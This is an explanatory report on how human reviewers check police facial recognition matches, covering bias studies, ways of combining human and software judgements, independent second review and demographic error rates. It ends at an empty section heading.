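
Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A *d′* of zero means people accept false pairs as often as true ones. The volunteers accepted 67% of the true pairs, so in the strictest band *d′* is 0.44 − (−0.80) = 1.24.

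A strict threshold leaves errors that are harder for people to spot, because it removes pairs of strangers who look only somewhat alike. The few pairs that pass are extremely similar by the software's measure. People and software judge faces differently, but their judgements overlap enough that these pairs also look alike to people.

A strict threshold leaves far fewer errors after human review than a lax one. In a million comparisons between strangers, a threshold of one in 1,000 lets through about 1,000 false positives, and people who accept 8.5% of them would leave about 85. A threshold of one in 100,000 lets through about ten, and people who accept 21% would leave about two. However, a reviewer is less likely to reject a false match if it was made at the strict threshold, which puts the few people wrongly matched there at greater risk of being misidentified.

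People's error rates also varied with the software. In the strictest band, they accepted about 17% of the false positives from two of the algorithms, about 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth, as calculated from the study's sensitivity figures. A force that compares products only on the software's error rates would miss this difference. However, each figure is based on only three pairs of faces, so a few unusual lookalikes could account for much of the gap.

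The volunteers also rejected a third of the true pairs, although the software had scored every true pair higher than any false one. The experiment's design probably raised this error rate. The researchers picked the true pairs with the lowest scores that still passed the strictest threshold, and nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged the volunteers to answer "different".

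In other ways the test was easier than police work. All the photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. Volunteers judged one pair at a time instead of a long list, and they didn't see the software's verdict, which can sway a reviewer. A police database is thousands of times larger than the study's set of faces, so it contains closer lookalikes. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better than their volunteers, but they didn't test any. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the study.

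### What review does to a set of leads

In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, the software produced 380 correct leads and 30 wrong ones. If reviewers accepted 67% of the correct leads and 21% of the wrong ones, about 255 correct leads and 6 wrong ones would remain. The share of correct leads would rise from 93% to 98%, but reviewers would have rejected 125 correct leads to remove 24 wrong ones.

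In the second version of the example, where the person was rarely in the database, the software produced 47.5 right leads and 47.5 wrong ones. The same reviewers would keep about 32 right leads and 10 wrong ones, raising the share that are right from 50% to 76%. They would remove more than two wrong leads for every right one they lost. In both versions, a reviewer's judgement of "same person" multiplies the odds that a lead is right by 0.67 ÷ 0.21, or about 3.2. Review is therefore useful, but if half the leads are wrong before it, about one in four of those that remain is still wrong.

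These figures are only an illustration. The rates come from untrained volunteers comparing good photographs, the searches are hypothetical, and every doubtful answer counts as a rejection. A real reviewer could forward a doubtful match with a warning, which would preserve some correct leads but also let through more false matches.

### Identifications by people and by software

Experiments with strangers' faces leave out the personal knowledge that police officers often have of local suspects. Figures from the Metropolitan Police suggest that people still make most of its identifications. Storer (2026), in *Who governs police AI?*, reports that the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects between April 2024 and March 2025 and identified 10,431 of them. Facial recognition software accounted for 2,126 identifications, and people made the other 8,305, or about 80%.

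Mike Neville obtained the figures through a freedom of information request. He is a former detective who founded the force's super-recogniser unit and still trains super-recognisers. He argues that the police should spend more on staff and less on software, so he has an interest in how people interpret the figures.

The figures show that software had not replaced human recognition in London, but they don't show that people are more accurate than software. They don't include how many identifications were correct, how many images the force put through the software, or how many of the suspects were in its database. Some of the 8,305 identifications may also have come from officers who already knew the suspect, a much easier task than comparing the faces of two strangers.

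Neville also says that Thames Valley Police has about 40 trained super-recognisers but consulted none of them before it arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old from Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes. The software had matched Choudhury to CCTV footage of another man.

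## How seeing the software's answer changes a reviewer's judgement

In most face-matching tests, people see only two faces. A police reviewer also knows that software has matched the faces, and may see a similarity score, the candidate's place in a ranked list and the candidate's criminal record.

Information other than the images can mislead a reviewer in several ways. Automation bias means giving the software's answer more weight than the reviewer's own evidence warrants, for example by accepting a doubtful match because it has a high score. Contextual bias means letting irrelevant case information alter a judgement about the images, such as seeing a stronger resemblance after reading that a candidate has robbed shops before. A reviewer can also trust the software too little and overrule it when it is right.

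Following the software is sensible when it is usually right and the pictures are unclear, so agreeing with it isn't a bias in itself. But a reviewer who simply follows the software isn't checking it, even if the case file records that a person confirmed the match.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Researchers study these effects with signal detection theory, a model of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. In this model, each pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of similarity. Pairs showing the same person give a stronger impression on average, but some pairs of strangers look more alike than some same-person pairs. The reviewer answers "same" when the impression is stronger than a personal cut-off, called the criterion.

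A reviewer can therefore accept more strangers for two different reasons. They may be worse at telling true pairs from false ones, which is lower sensitivity, or they may require less resemblance before answering "same", which is a lower criterion. The *d′* introduced earlier measures sensitivity. The criterion, *c*, comes from the same two figures, the share of true pairs that the reviewer accepts (*H*) and the share of false pairs (*F*):

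*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

When *c* is zero, the reviewer is as likely to accept a pair of images showing different people as to reject a pair showing the same person. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards answering "different", and a negative *c* means they lean towards "same".

For example, a reviewer who accepts 70% of true pairs and 20% of false ones has a *d′* of 1.37 and a *c* of 0.16. A colleague who accepts 80% and 30% has the same *d′* but a *c* of −0.16. The colleague is just as good at telling faces apart, but correctly accepts ten more of every hundred true pairs and wrongly accepts ten more of every hundred false ones.

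### Labels that give away an answer

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw only the faces. The others saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", and believed that a computer or another person had chosen it. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw the "same" label and the rest saw the "different" label, so the labels were right half the time.

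When two faces belonged to different people, volunteers answered "same" for 25% of the pairs labelled "same" and 17% of those labelled "different". When the faces belonged to the same person, the figures were 72% and 66%. The volunteers' ability to tell faces apart (sensitivity) did not differ reliably between the two labels, but they needed less resemblance to answer "same" when a pair was labelled "same" (a criterion of 0.05, compared with 0.27 for "different" labels). On average, a label moved their ratings by 0.39 of a point.

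The label had almost the same effect on volunteers' judgements whether they were told it came from a computer or a person, although more of them said they distrusted identifications made by other people than by a computer. A second reviewer who knows a colleague's answer may therefore be as easily swayed as one who knows the software's answer.

Police reviewers mostly see the equivalent of a "same" label, because the software sends them only suggested matches. Volunteers who saw no labels accepted 70% of true pairs and 19% of false ones, so their answer of "same" multiplied the odds of a true match by about 3.7. When volunteers saw a "same" label, their answer of "same" multiplied the odds by only about 2.9. The size of this drop is uncertain because the margins of error for the two groups overlap.

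Edakoth and colleagues hid the software's verdict from their volunteers, who accepted 21% of the false positives in the strictest band. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, the criterion was 0.11 lower in the "same" condition than in the unlabelled one. If seeing a "same" verdict lowered the criterion of Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers by as much, they would accept about 25%.

The effect is larger when faces are harder to compare. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with 150 volunteers, some of whom saw pairs in which one face had a digitally added mask. Masks reduced accuracy from about 80% to between 63% and 70%. They also increased the influence of the software's "same" and "different" labels on how readily volunteers judged two faces to be the same person. The difference in this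 threshold, or criterion, between the two labels rose from 0.21 to 0.45. But average confidence was 1.88 both with and without masks, on a scale where 3 means absolute certainty.

In a second experiment, with 497 volunteers, Barragan and colleagues told those judging masked faces that the computer was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The difference in criterion was 0.16 for those told 65% and 0.25 for those told 95%. Both were below the first experiment's 0.45, although only the drop to 0.16 was statistically significant. Knowing that the software makes mistakes seems to reduce people's reliance on it. But the labels were again right only half the time, and the volunteers generally still believed the accuracy figure they had heard.

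| Experiment | Label | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| | Same | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| | Different | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | Same | 82% | 21% | 1.74 | −0.06 |
| | Different | 75% | 16% | 1.66 | 0.15 |
| Masks, no accuracy figure | Same | 59% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
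| | Different | 52% | 13% | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| Masks, "95% accurate" | Same | 67% | 32% | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| | Different | 61% | 21% | 1.09 | 0.27 |
| Masks, "65% accurate" | Same | 66% | 29% | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| | Different | 59% | 24% | 0.94 | 0.24 |

When faces were masked and reviewers saw no accuracy figure, sensitivity was also lower for "same" labels than for "different" ones. The margins of error overlap, but labels may sometimes affect how well people compare difficult faces as well as which answer they favour. In that condition, a reviewer's agreement with a "same" label multiplied the odds of a true match by only about 1.8.

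Labels that are right half the time are a poor model of modern software. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, used labels that were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. They ran three experiments with 30 students in each. When they told students to ignore the labels, accuracy on pairs of strangers was 69% with a correct label and 61% with a wrong one. When they told students to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong, which is closer to a police reviewer's task, the figures were 70% and 48%.

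In the third experiment, the labels were always correct for the first two-thirds of the test, and the students got feedback during the first third. In the last third, where some labels were wrong, accuracy on pairs of strangers was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. This estimate is rough because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of strangers. Across all wrongly labelled pairs, accuracy was reliably lower than in the first experiment, but not reliably lower than in the second. Even so, the result suggests that people check a system less carefully once it has a good record, and police software has a far better record than these labels.

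### Overruling a correct answer

People don't always defer to the software, however. Students in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment rejected nearly a quarter of the correct labels. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarises five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which a simulated system with more than 90% accuracy helped people match faces. People did better with its help than without it. They still did worse than the system alone, because they overturned correct answers and missed wrong ones.

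Simple arithmetic shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose a system is right on 92% of pairs, a reviewer is right on 75%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 29 of every 100 pairs. The system will be right in about 23 of these and the reviewer in about 6. A reviewer who always trusts their own eyes will bring the team's accuracy down to 75%. To improve on the system, the reviewer would have to recognise the few disagreements in which they are right.

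Overall accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a correct match and accepting a wrong one, but the first loses a lead and the second can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. A force may accept several lost leads to avoid one wrongful arrest, so higher overall accuracy isn't enough reason to leave the decision to the software.

### Time pressure and long sessions

People rely more on the software when they have less time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed pairs of faces to 129 people for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

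The system's help improved accuracy however long people saw the faces, and it helped most when they saw them for the shortest time. Even with this help, people did worse on average than the system alone. When the system was wrong, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so answering before seeing the system's answer did not fully protect them from its errors.

The design may have exaggerated this reliance, because participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer. An earlier version of the experiment with an easier test showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant. The researchers also created the system's mistakes artificially, by choosing pairs that real software had matched correctly, though narrowly, and reversing its answer. Real false positives could be harder to spot.

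Time pressure also affects people working without software. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) gave 80 students 200 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed different people, with a target time of between 2 and 10 seconds per pair. Sensitivity, the ability to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, was slightly lower at 2 and 4 seconds than at 10 seconds. The criterion, the students' overall leaning towards answering "same" or "different", did not change reliably with the time target.

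The students' criterion did shift over the session, gradually moving towards answering "same". They correctly rejected 74% of pairs showing different people in the first fifth of the test but only 53% in the last fifth. They correctly accepted 66% of pairs showing the same person in the first fifth and 81% in the last. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) had found both changes in two earlier experiments, reported in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*.

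An officer responding to live alerts, most of which are correct, might also become more inclined to accept a match. This is less clear for a reviewer working through candidate lists, since almost every face on a list belongs to someone other than the person the reviewer is trying to identify.

### Scores and biographies

Police software often displays other information alongside a suggested match. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka tested how scores and biographical details affected 149 American adults, who presumably had no training in comparing faces. They took stills of two suspects from real investigations and found three lookalikes for each. None of the lookalikes was the suspect, so every participant who picked one as the culprit was wrong.

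For one list, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.21 for the face with the highest score, 3.58 for the middle one and 3.20 for the lowest.

The scores did not affect whom participants chose as the culprit. Of the 110 who chose someone, 34.5% picked the candidate with a score of 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84. Only 37 of the 149 participants, about a quarter, said none of the candidates matched.

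For the other list, the researchers randomly assigned biographies to the candidates. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes and was recently out on parole, one had been in prison at the time of the crime, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The biographies affected the similarity ratings less, with averages of 3.53 for the man with convictions, 3.22 for the prisoner and 3.14 for the former coastguard. But they clearly affected the choice of culprit. Of the 84 participants who chose someone, 51.2% picked the man with convictions, 26.2% the prisoner and 22.6% the former coastguard.

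A previous robbery conviction may be relevant to whether someone committed a robbery, but not to whether two photographs show the same face. If a reviewer lets the conviction influence the comparison, and a detective then treats the conviction and the match as separate reasons for suspicion, the detective is counting the conviction twice.

The experiment can't show that biographies are more misleading than scores. All the faces in the score task were white and all those in the biography task were Black, while most participants were white. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, and bias tends to be stronger when a comparison is difficult. Participants also remembered little of what they had read. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. Some of those who picked the prisoner may have noticed his criminal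 record but not his alibi.

Showing similarity percentages had little clear effect in an experiment based on SARI, the Italian police's facial recognition system. SARI compares a probe image with more than 10 million stored pictures and always returns 50 candidates, each with a percentage. Police sometimes tell officers to disregard the percentages. To test whether people can ignore them, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, asked 180 untrained people to study a face for five seconds and then look for it in a list of 50. Half of the lists included the person. Participants could compare any candidate side by side with the original face.

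Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw no percentages, people who saw them, and people who saw them but were told to ignore them. When candidates appeared one at a time, people told to ignore the percentages made about 47 side-by-side comparisons, against 27 for people who saw no percentages. They answered correctly for 48% of lists, compared with 65% for people who saw no percentages. Each combination of layout and instruction had only 20 participants, so this difference could be due to chance, but a harmful effect can't be ruled out.

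The layout of the list had a clearer effect. When the right person was not on the list, participants picked a wrong one 28% of the time if they saw several candidates together in a grid, and 41% of the time if they saw four in a column.

### The order of the list

Fingerprint examiners also receive ranked lists from a computer search. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), Dror and Wertheim added altered lists to the normal work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study. In the first of three experiments, each examiner compared 160 marks with lists of 10 or 20 prints. The researchers left the matching print out of most lists and put it at or near the top or bottom of some others.

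In 55,200 comparisons, examiners identified the wrong person's fingerprint 49 times. These errors were concentrated in the first two places on the software's list, even when the correct print was further down. The pattern remained after the researchers removed 37 errors that might have been clicking mistakes, although only 12 errors were left.

Prints near the top may have attracted more errors because they looked more like the mark. But in a second experiment the researchers shuffled some of the lists, and wrong identifications were again more common near the top. This makes it more likely that position itself influenced the examiners.

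The evidence on missed matches is weaker. In the first experiment, examiners missed about 27% of the matching prints, and position alone made no significant difference. But when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match that was not at the top. Shuffling increased missed matches in the second experiment but not in the third.

Changing the range of scores had no overall effect on missed matches in either of the later experiments. A candidate's rank may therefore matter more than its score. This could also help explain the similarity ratings in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, where the candidate with a score of 98 always came first. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police unit that is considering hiding the scores and shuffling the list.

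### From volunteers to trained officers

The fingerprint examiners were the only working professionals in these experiments. The face-matching participants were students or members of the public, but many real users also lack formal training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training. Across seven federal agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches.

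The direction of these effects is more likely to apply to police work than their exact size. Police software is much more accurate than most of the simulated systems, which gives officers more reason to trust it but could also make them less alert to its rare mistakes. Probe images are often worse than the pictures in the experiments, and the results with masks suggest that this would increase reliance on the software. But officers can often take longer over a retrospective search, and they know that a mistake could harm someone.

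Trained facial examiners may be less swayed by the software's answer because they tend to be more cautious about declaring a match. But their threshold for declaring a match can still shift, and professional experience does not seem to prevent bias in similar work. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another study, misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did undergraduates.

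## Combining human and software judgements

Seeing the software's answer can sway a reviewer, so it matters how a force combines the two judgements. Usually a person sees the software's answer and approves or rejects it. A force can instead have the person and the software rate a pair of faces separately, then average their ratings. It can also ask two people to review the pair without seeing each other's answers.

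### Approving or rejecting the software's answer

People who check the software's answers usually do worse than the software would alone. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed 94 people 192 pairs of faces. Most pairs came with an answer from a freely available program that was right about 93% of the time. On average, people did better with the program's answers than without them, but not as well as the program. However, 40 of the 94 beat the program when they saw its answers but were not told how accurate it was, and 30 beat it without seeing its answers. Each score is based on only 48 pairs, so some people probably beat the program by luck.

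One possible remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried this with 86 people. Participants saw the software's answer only if it contradicted their own, and could then change their minds, which they did 44% of the time. Their final answers were right for 93.2% of pairs of faces, compared with 92.5% for the software alone and about 92.3% when the same people saw its answer from the start. The difference between the two ways of showing the answer was not statistically significant.

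Deciding before seeing the program's answer changed which mistakes people made. They rejected fewer of its correct answers but caught only 62% of its errors, compared with 72% when they saw its answer immediately (calculated from the study's figures). In about a quarter of the cases where the program was wrong, participants had already made the same mistake, so nothing prompted them to look again. A police force that orders a second look only when the reviewer and the software disagree would likewise not re-examine a false match that both had accepted.

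### Averaging separate ratings

*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) examines when averaging improves accuracy. It reuses answers from 27 forensic facial examiners, 32 students and 14 people without face-identification training who were attending a specialist meeting. These 73 people had each judged 84 pairs of faces, half of them showing the same person. They saw each pair for 30 seconds and rated it from 1 (sure it was the same person) to 5 (sure it was different people). The software was a neural network published in 2015.

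The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, as in the 2018 test of examiners. The curve plots the share of true pairs a rater accepts against the share of false pairs they accept, at every possible cut-off on the rating scale. Comparing each of the 42 true pairs with each of the 42 false pairs gives 1,764 comparisons. The software's AUC of 0.947 means that it rated the true pair as more alike in about 1,670 of them.

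Before averaging, Phillips and colleagues had to put the software's scores on the human scale:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score) × (highest rating − lowest rating) + lowest rating

The scores here are distances between templates, so a higher score means the faces are less alike. Suppose the distances run from 20 to 120 and one pair scores 45. That is a quarter of the way along the range, so it becomes 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. If a person rated the pair 3, the average of the two ratings is 2.5.

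Averaging two judgements helped most when the partners were about equally accurate. The correlation between the gap in their accuracy and the benefit of averaging was −0.90 when people were paired with the software and −0.74 across all 2,628 possible pairs of people. Under what Phillips and colleagues call the proximal accuracy rule, two judgements should be combined only if the partners are close in accuracy.

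The researchers tried different limits on the gap between a person's AUC and the software's to find out how close the two need to be. If the gap was within the limit, they averaged the two ratings. Otherwise they used the software's score alone. A limit of 0.092 gave the best overall results, so a person with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve on software with an AUC of 0.947, despite making almost three times as many ordering errors. People further behind usually made the result worse.

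A weaker partner can help because people and software make different mistakes. A simple model shows how much this matters. If two raters' ratings are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging beats the better rater when

weaker rater's *d′* ÷ stronger rater's *d′* > √(2(1 + *r*)) − 1

If two raters' errors are unrelated, a simple average of their ratings outperforms the stronger rater alone only when the weaker rater's sensitivity (*d′*) is at least 41% of the stronger one's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the threshold rises to 67%. In the example above, the person's *d′* is about 65% of the software's, which is above the first threshold but slightly below the second.

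The researchers repeated the analysis with the 184 people and 20 difficult pairs from the 2018 test, using the best algorithm from that test. The table shows the average AUC for each approach.

| Approach | 73 people, 84 pairs | 184 people, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the software | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Averaged within the limit, otherwise software alone | 0.969 | 0.975 |
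| Two people, in the best available pairings | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Two people, paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |

Averaging everyone's judgements with the software's was risky. In the first test, 18 of the 73 people made the result worse than the software alone, and in the second, the average result was worse. The best limit was 0.092 in the first test and 0.188 in the second, so a force can't simply adopt 0.092 as its own. The researchers also chose the limits and the best pairings using the same answers they then scored, so the gains would probably be smaller in new cases.

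### As software improves

Today's software is much better than these networks from 2015 and 2017. According to Edakoth and colleagues, modern systems can miss fewer than 1% of true pairs while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of strangers on the kind of pictures governments typically use.

The more accurate the software, the less a human partner can add. If the software's AUC is 0.99, averaging can raise it by at most 0.01. If a partner still needed about 65% of the software's sensitivity for averaging to help, they would need an AUC of about 0.94, slightly above the median examiner's 0.93 in the 2018 test. This rough extrapolation suggests that, on clear pictures, averaging in an ordinary reviewer's rating could often give less accurate results than good software alone.

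Human review can still be useful. A person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well they catch the software's false positives, since the software is wrong about every one of them. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers might have been too inaccurate to improve an average of human and software judgements, but they caught most of the false positives they saw. The researchers expect people to catch fewer of the false positives that pass even stricter thresholds than those tested.

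Police searches also differ from these averaging experiments because the software has already selected the candidates for their high scores, so those scores may be of little further use in identifying the right one. Nobody has established how accurate a reviewer must be for averaging to help with a real candidate list.

Kokje and colleagues suggest sending people only the cases where the software is uncertain. In their experiments, the program's wrong answers clustered near its threshold, so this could save time without missing many errors. In police work, however, it would mean that nobody checks high-scoring lookalikes.

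### Two independent reviewers

In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) asked 113 people to judge the same 80 pairs three times in one session, then averaged different people's ratings to measure what extra reviewers add. Individuals were right about 81% of the time, groups of two 84.9% and groups of three 88.5%. If people's errors were unrelated, a majority vote of three would be right about 91% of the time. The real groups did worse, partly because almost everyone gets certain pairs wrong.

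The gains were smaller for pairs showing different people. Individuals correctly rejected 78.7% of these pairs on their first attempt, groups of two 80.0% and groups of three 81.7%. Participants became more likely to answer "same" as the session went on, which may have hidden some of the benefit. When another 83 people did the test once a week instead, the figures were 77.3%, 81.5% and 84.8%.

Averaging one person's repeated answers also helped, but less, with three attempts giving 84.0%. People changed their decision at least once on 36% of the pairs showing different people. A force with only one reviewer available could have them judge a difficult pair again without looking at their earlier answer.

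Police could also require both reviewers to accept a match instead of averaging their ratings. If two reviewers performed like Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers and made unrelated errors, both would accept 45% of true pairs, compared with 67% for one reviewer, and 4% of the hardest false pairs, compared with 21%. In the earlier example with 47.5 correct leads and 47.5 wrong ones, about 21 correct leads and two wrong ones would remain. About 91% of the remaining leads would be correct, compared with 76% after one review, but police would lose more than half of the correct leads. If the reviewers tended to make the same errors, more false matches would get through.

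Teams of specialists can be very accurate. On a proficiency test of 20 comparisons, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports an AUC of 97.4% for the group decisions of forensic laboratories, compared with 91.0% for individual examiners, 88.0% for super-recognisers and 87.6% for software. Examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the test, or about 26 minutes per comparison, and super-recognisers spent 1.1 hours. Taking this long is practical in a serious investigation but not for a live alert.

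### Keeping the second review independent

A second reviewer is less useful if they know what the first one decided. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short videos resembling CCTV footage, each followed by a photograph that might show the same man. For some videos, they first told participants what a super-recogniser had supposedly decided. When the photograph showed somebody else, participants correctly rejected it 76% of the time if the super-recogniser had called it a match, and 83% if the super-recogniser had rejected it. When they were given no opinion, they were right 79% of the time, which was not significantly different from 76%.

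People with better face memory were no less swayed, although only one participant scored as highly as a typical super-recogniser. The task also relied on memory, whereas a police reviewer can usually look at both pictures together.

Firearms examiners show a similar pattern in real cases. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) cites a European study in which the odds of a second examiner disagreeing with the first were five times higher when the second did not know the first's conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner was more senior. Nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so the study can't show whether the blind reviews were more accurate.

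Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. They describe an examiner who wrongly matched bullets in a 2023 proficiency test. A colleague who knew his conclusion checked it and agreed.

The EU's AI Act requires two people to separately verify some biometric identifications, but separate reviews are not necessarily blind. If the first reviewer forwards only possible matches, as in the NYPD's peer review, the second can guess the first one's answer just from receiving the case. To prevent this, a force would have to also forward some candidates that the first reviewer rejected.

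### Controlling what reviewers see

Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding similarity scores, shuffling the candidates and withholding biographical details. They did not test these remedies, and the evidence for each differs.

Hiding similarity scores probably reduces accuracy only slightly. When Kokje and colleagues showed 75 people the scores as well as the program's answer, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. The scores helped when the program was right but did not help people catch its errors.

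Shuffling the candidates prevents reviewers from favouring whoever comes first, but it also hides useful information, since good software usually ranks the right person first. It may also cause more missed matches, although Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint results were mixed. A force could reduce these drawbacks by shuffling only a short list.

For biographical details, Stewart and Kukucka recommend a version of linear sequential unmasking, a procedure that controls the order in which an examiner receives information. For a facial match, it could work as follows:

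1. The reviewer sees only the probe image and records which features are clear enough to compare.
2. They compare it with the candidates' photographs and record a conclusion.
3. They see the similarity scores, and record any change to their conclusion and the reason for it.
4. The investigator considers criminal records and other case information separately.

*Biased and Biasing* explains that the procedure is meant to stop examiners from reasoning backwards from the suspect to the evidence. The FBI Laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because its examiners had reasoned this way when they wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Recording changes lets others see when a score or a colleague's opinion has changed someone's mind, though it won't prevent bias.

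*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes how Bill Thompson modelled the effect of forensic decisions on convictions. He found that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker resemblance. He was replying to people who object that context makes examiners more accurate. The detective can also still consider a criminal record that is withheld from the reviewer.

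Another remedy is to add faces to the candidate list of people who cannot be the culprit, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. In an ordinary search, a reviewer who picks an innocent person may never learn of the mistake. Suppose a list contains eight candidates from the database and two known-innocent faces, and reviewers pick one of those two in 2% of searches. If the culprit is not on the list and all ten faces are equally likely to be picked, reviewers are probably picking an innocent candidate from the database in another 8% of searches. This estimate works only if the added faces look as similar to the probe image as the software's candidates do.

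Complete test cases, in which the force knows the right answer, can also measure missed matches. Scurich and Albright argue that a useful proficiency test must vary in difficulty, count inconclusive answers and avoid suggesting that a match is present. Some examiners in the 2023 bullet test assumed there had to be a match, although none of the bullets matched. Hidden tests would also show which reviewers are accurate enough for averaging their judgements to help.

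### Reasons and responsibility

Averaging is easier to justify in a laboratory study than in a police decision. An officer has to explain the grounds for an arrest, and an average rating doesn't provide any. Suppose a reviewer rates a pair 4, leaning towards "different people", and the software's rescaled score is 1. The average is 2.5, on the "same person" side of the midpoint, so the result would be a match, even though the only person who examined the faces doubted it. It would be unclear who was responsible for that conclusion.

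Hahn and colleagues found that super-recognisers give more extreme ratings, so a simple average can also give a super-recogniser more influence than an equally accurate examiner. A force could adjust for this, but it would need many test results from each person.

These objections are strongest when an average settles the identification. A force could instead use averages to choose which possible matches to examine fully, then have a named reviewer compare the faces and give reasons. For the final decision, two blind written conclusions have an advantage over an average because they keep any disagreement on record, and the investigator has to deal with it before acting.

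## Whether human review corrects demographic bias

Facial recognition software can make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and so can the people who check its results. In its *Summary* (2025) of a laboratory test, the Home Office accepts that the software police use to search the Police National Database is more likely to suggest wrong matches for some groups. It argues that training and guidance "ensure the bias in the algorithm does not influence investigations", because a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every possible match. The summary gives no figures, overall or by group, for how often these people catch wrong matches.

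### The 2025 laboratory test

For this test, the National Physical Laboratory used a 2022 Metropolitan Police set of photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 of men and 30,000 of women from each of three ethnic groups. To test searches for people who weren't in the database, it left out the volunteer's own photograph.

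When the right person was in the database, the software almost always ranked them first, whatever their ethnicity. Differences between ethnic groups appeared when the right person was missing, and when the testers set a high match threshold.

| Person in the probe image | False positives at 0.70 | False positives at 0.80 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 91.3% |
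| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, most of the false positives for Black people came from searches for Black women, who had a false positive rate of 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

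The ratio between the Black and White rates (about 140 to 1) is very uncertain, because the White rate of 0.04% comes from very few false matches and its standard error is as large as the rate itself. The balanced database also makes the ratio larger than it would be in practice. Arrests of White people outnumber arrests of Black people by about 8.6 to 1, so a real custody database contains many more potential lookalikes for a White suspect. If false matches were always between people of the same ethnic group, the ratio would fall to roughly 16 to 1 in a database of the same size with that mix.

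At a threshold of 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the software found only about 92% of the people who were in the database. It missed Black people more often than White or Asian people, and reviewers cannot correct these misses because they never see them.

A false match harms the person the software wrongly returns, not the person in the probe image, though the two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex. The laboratory excluded correction by operators from its study, so the results neither support nor contradict the Home Office's claim about reviewers.

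### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

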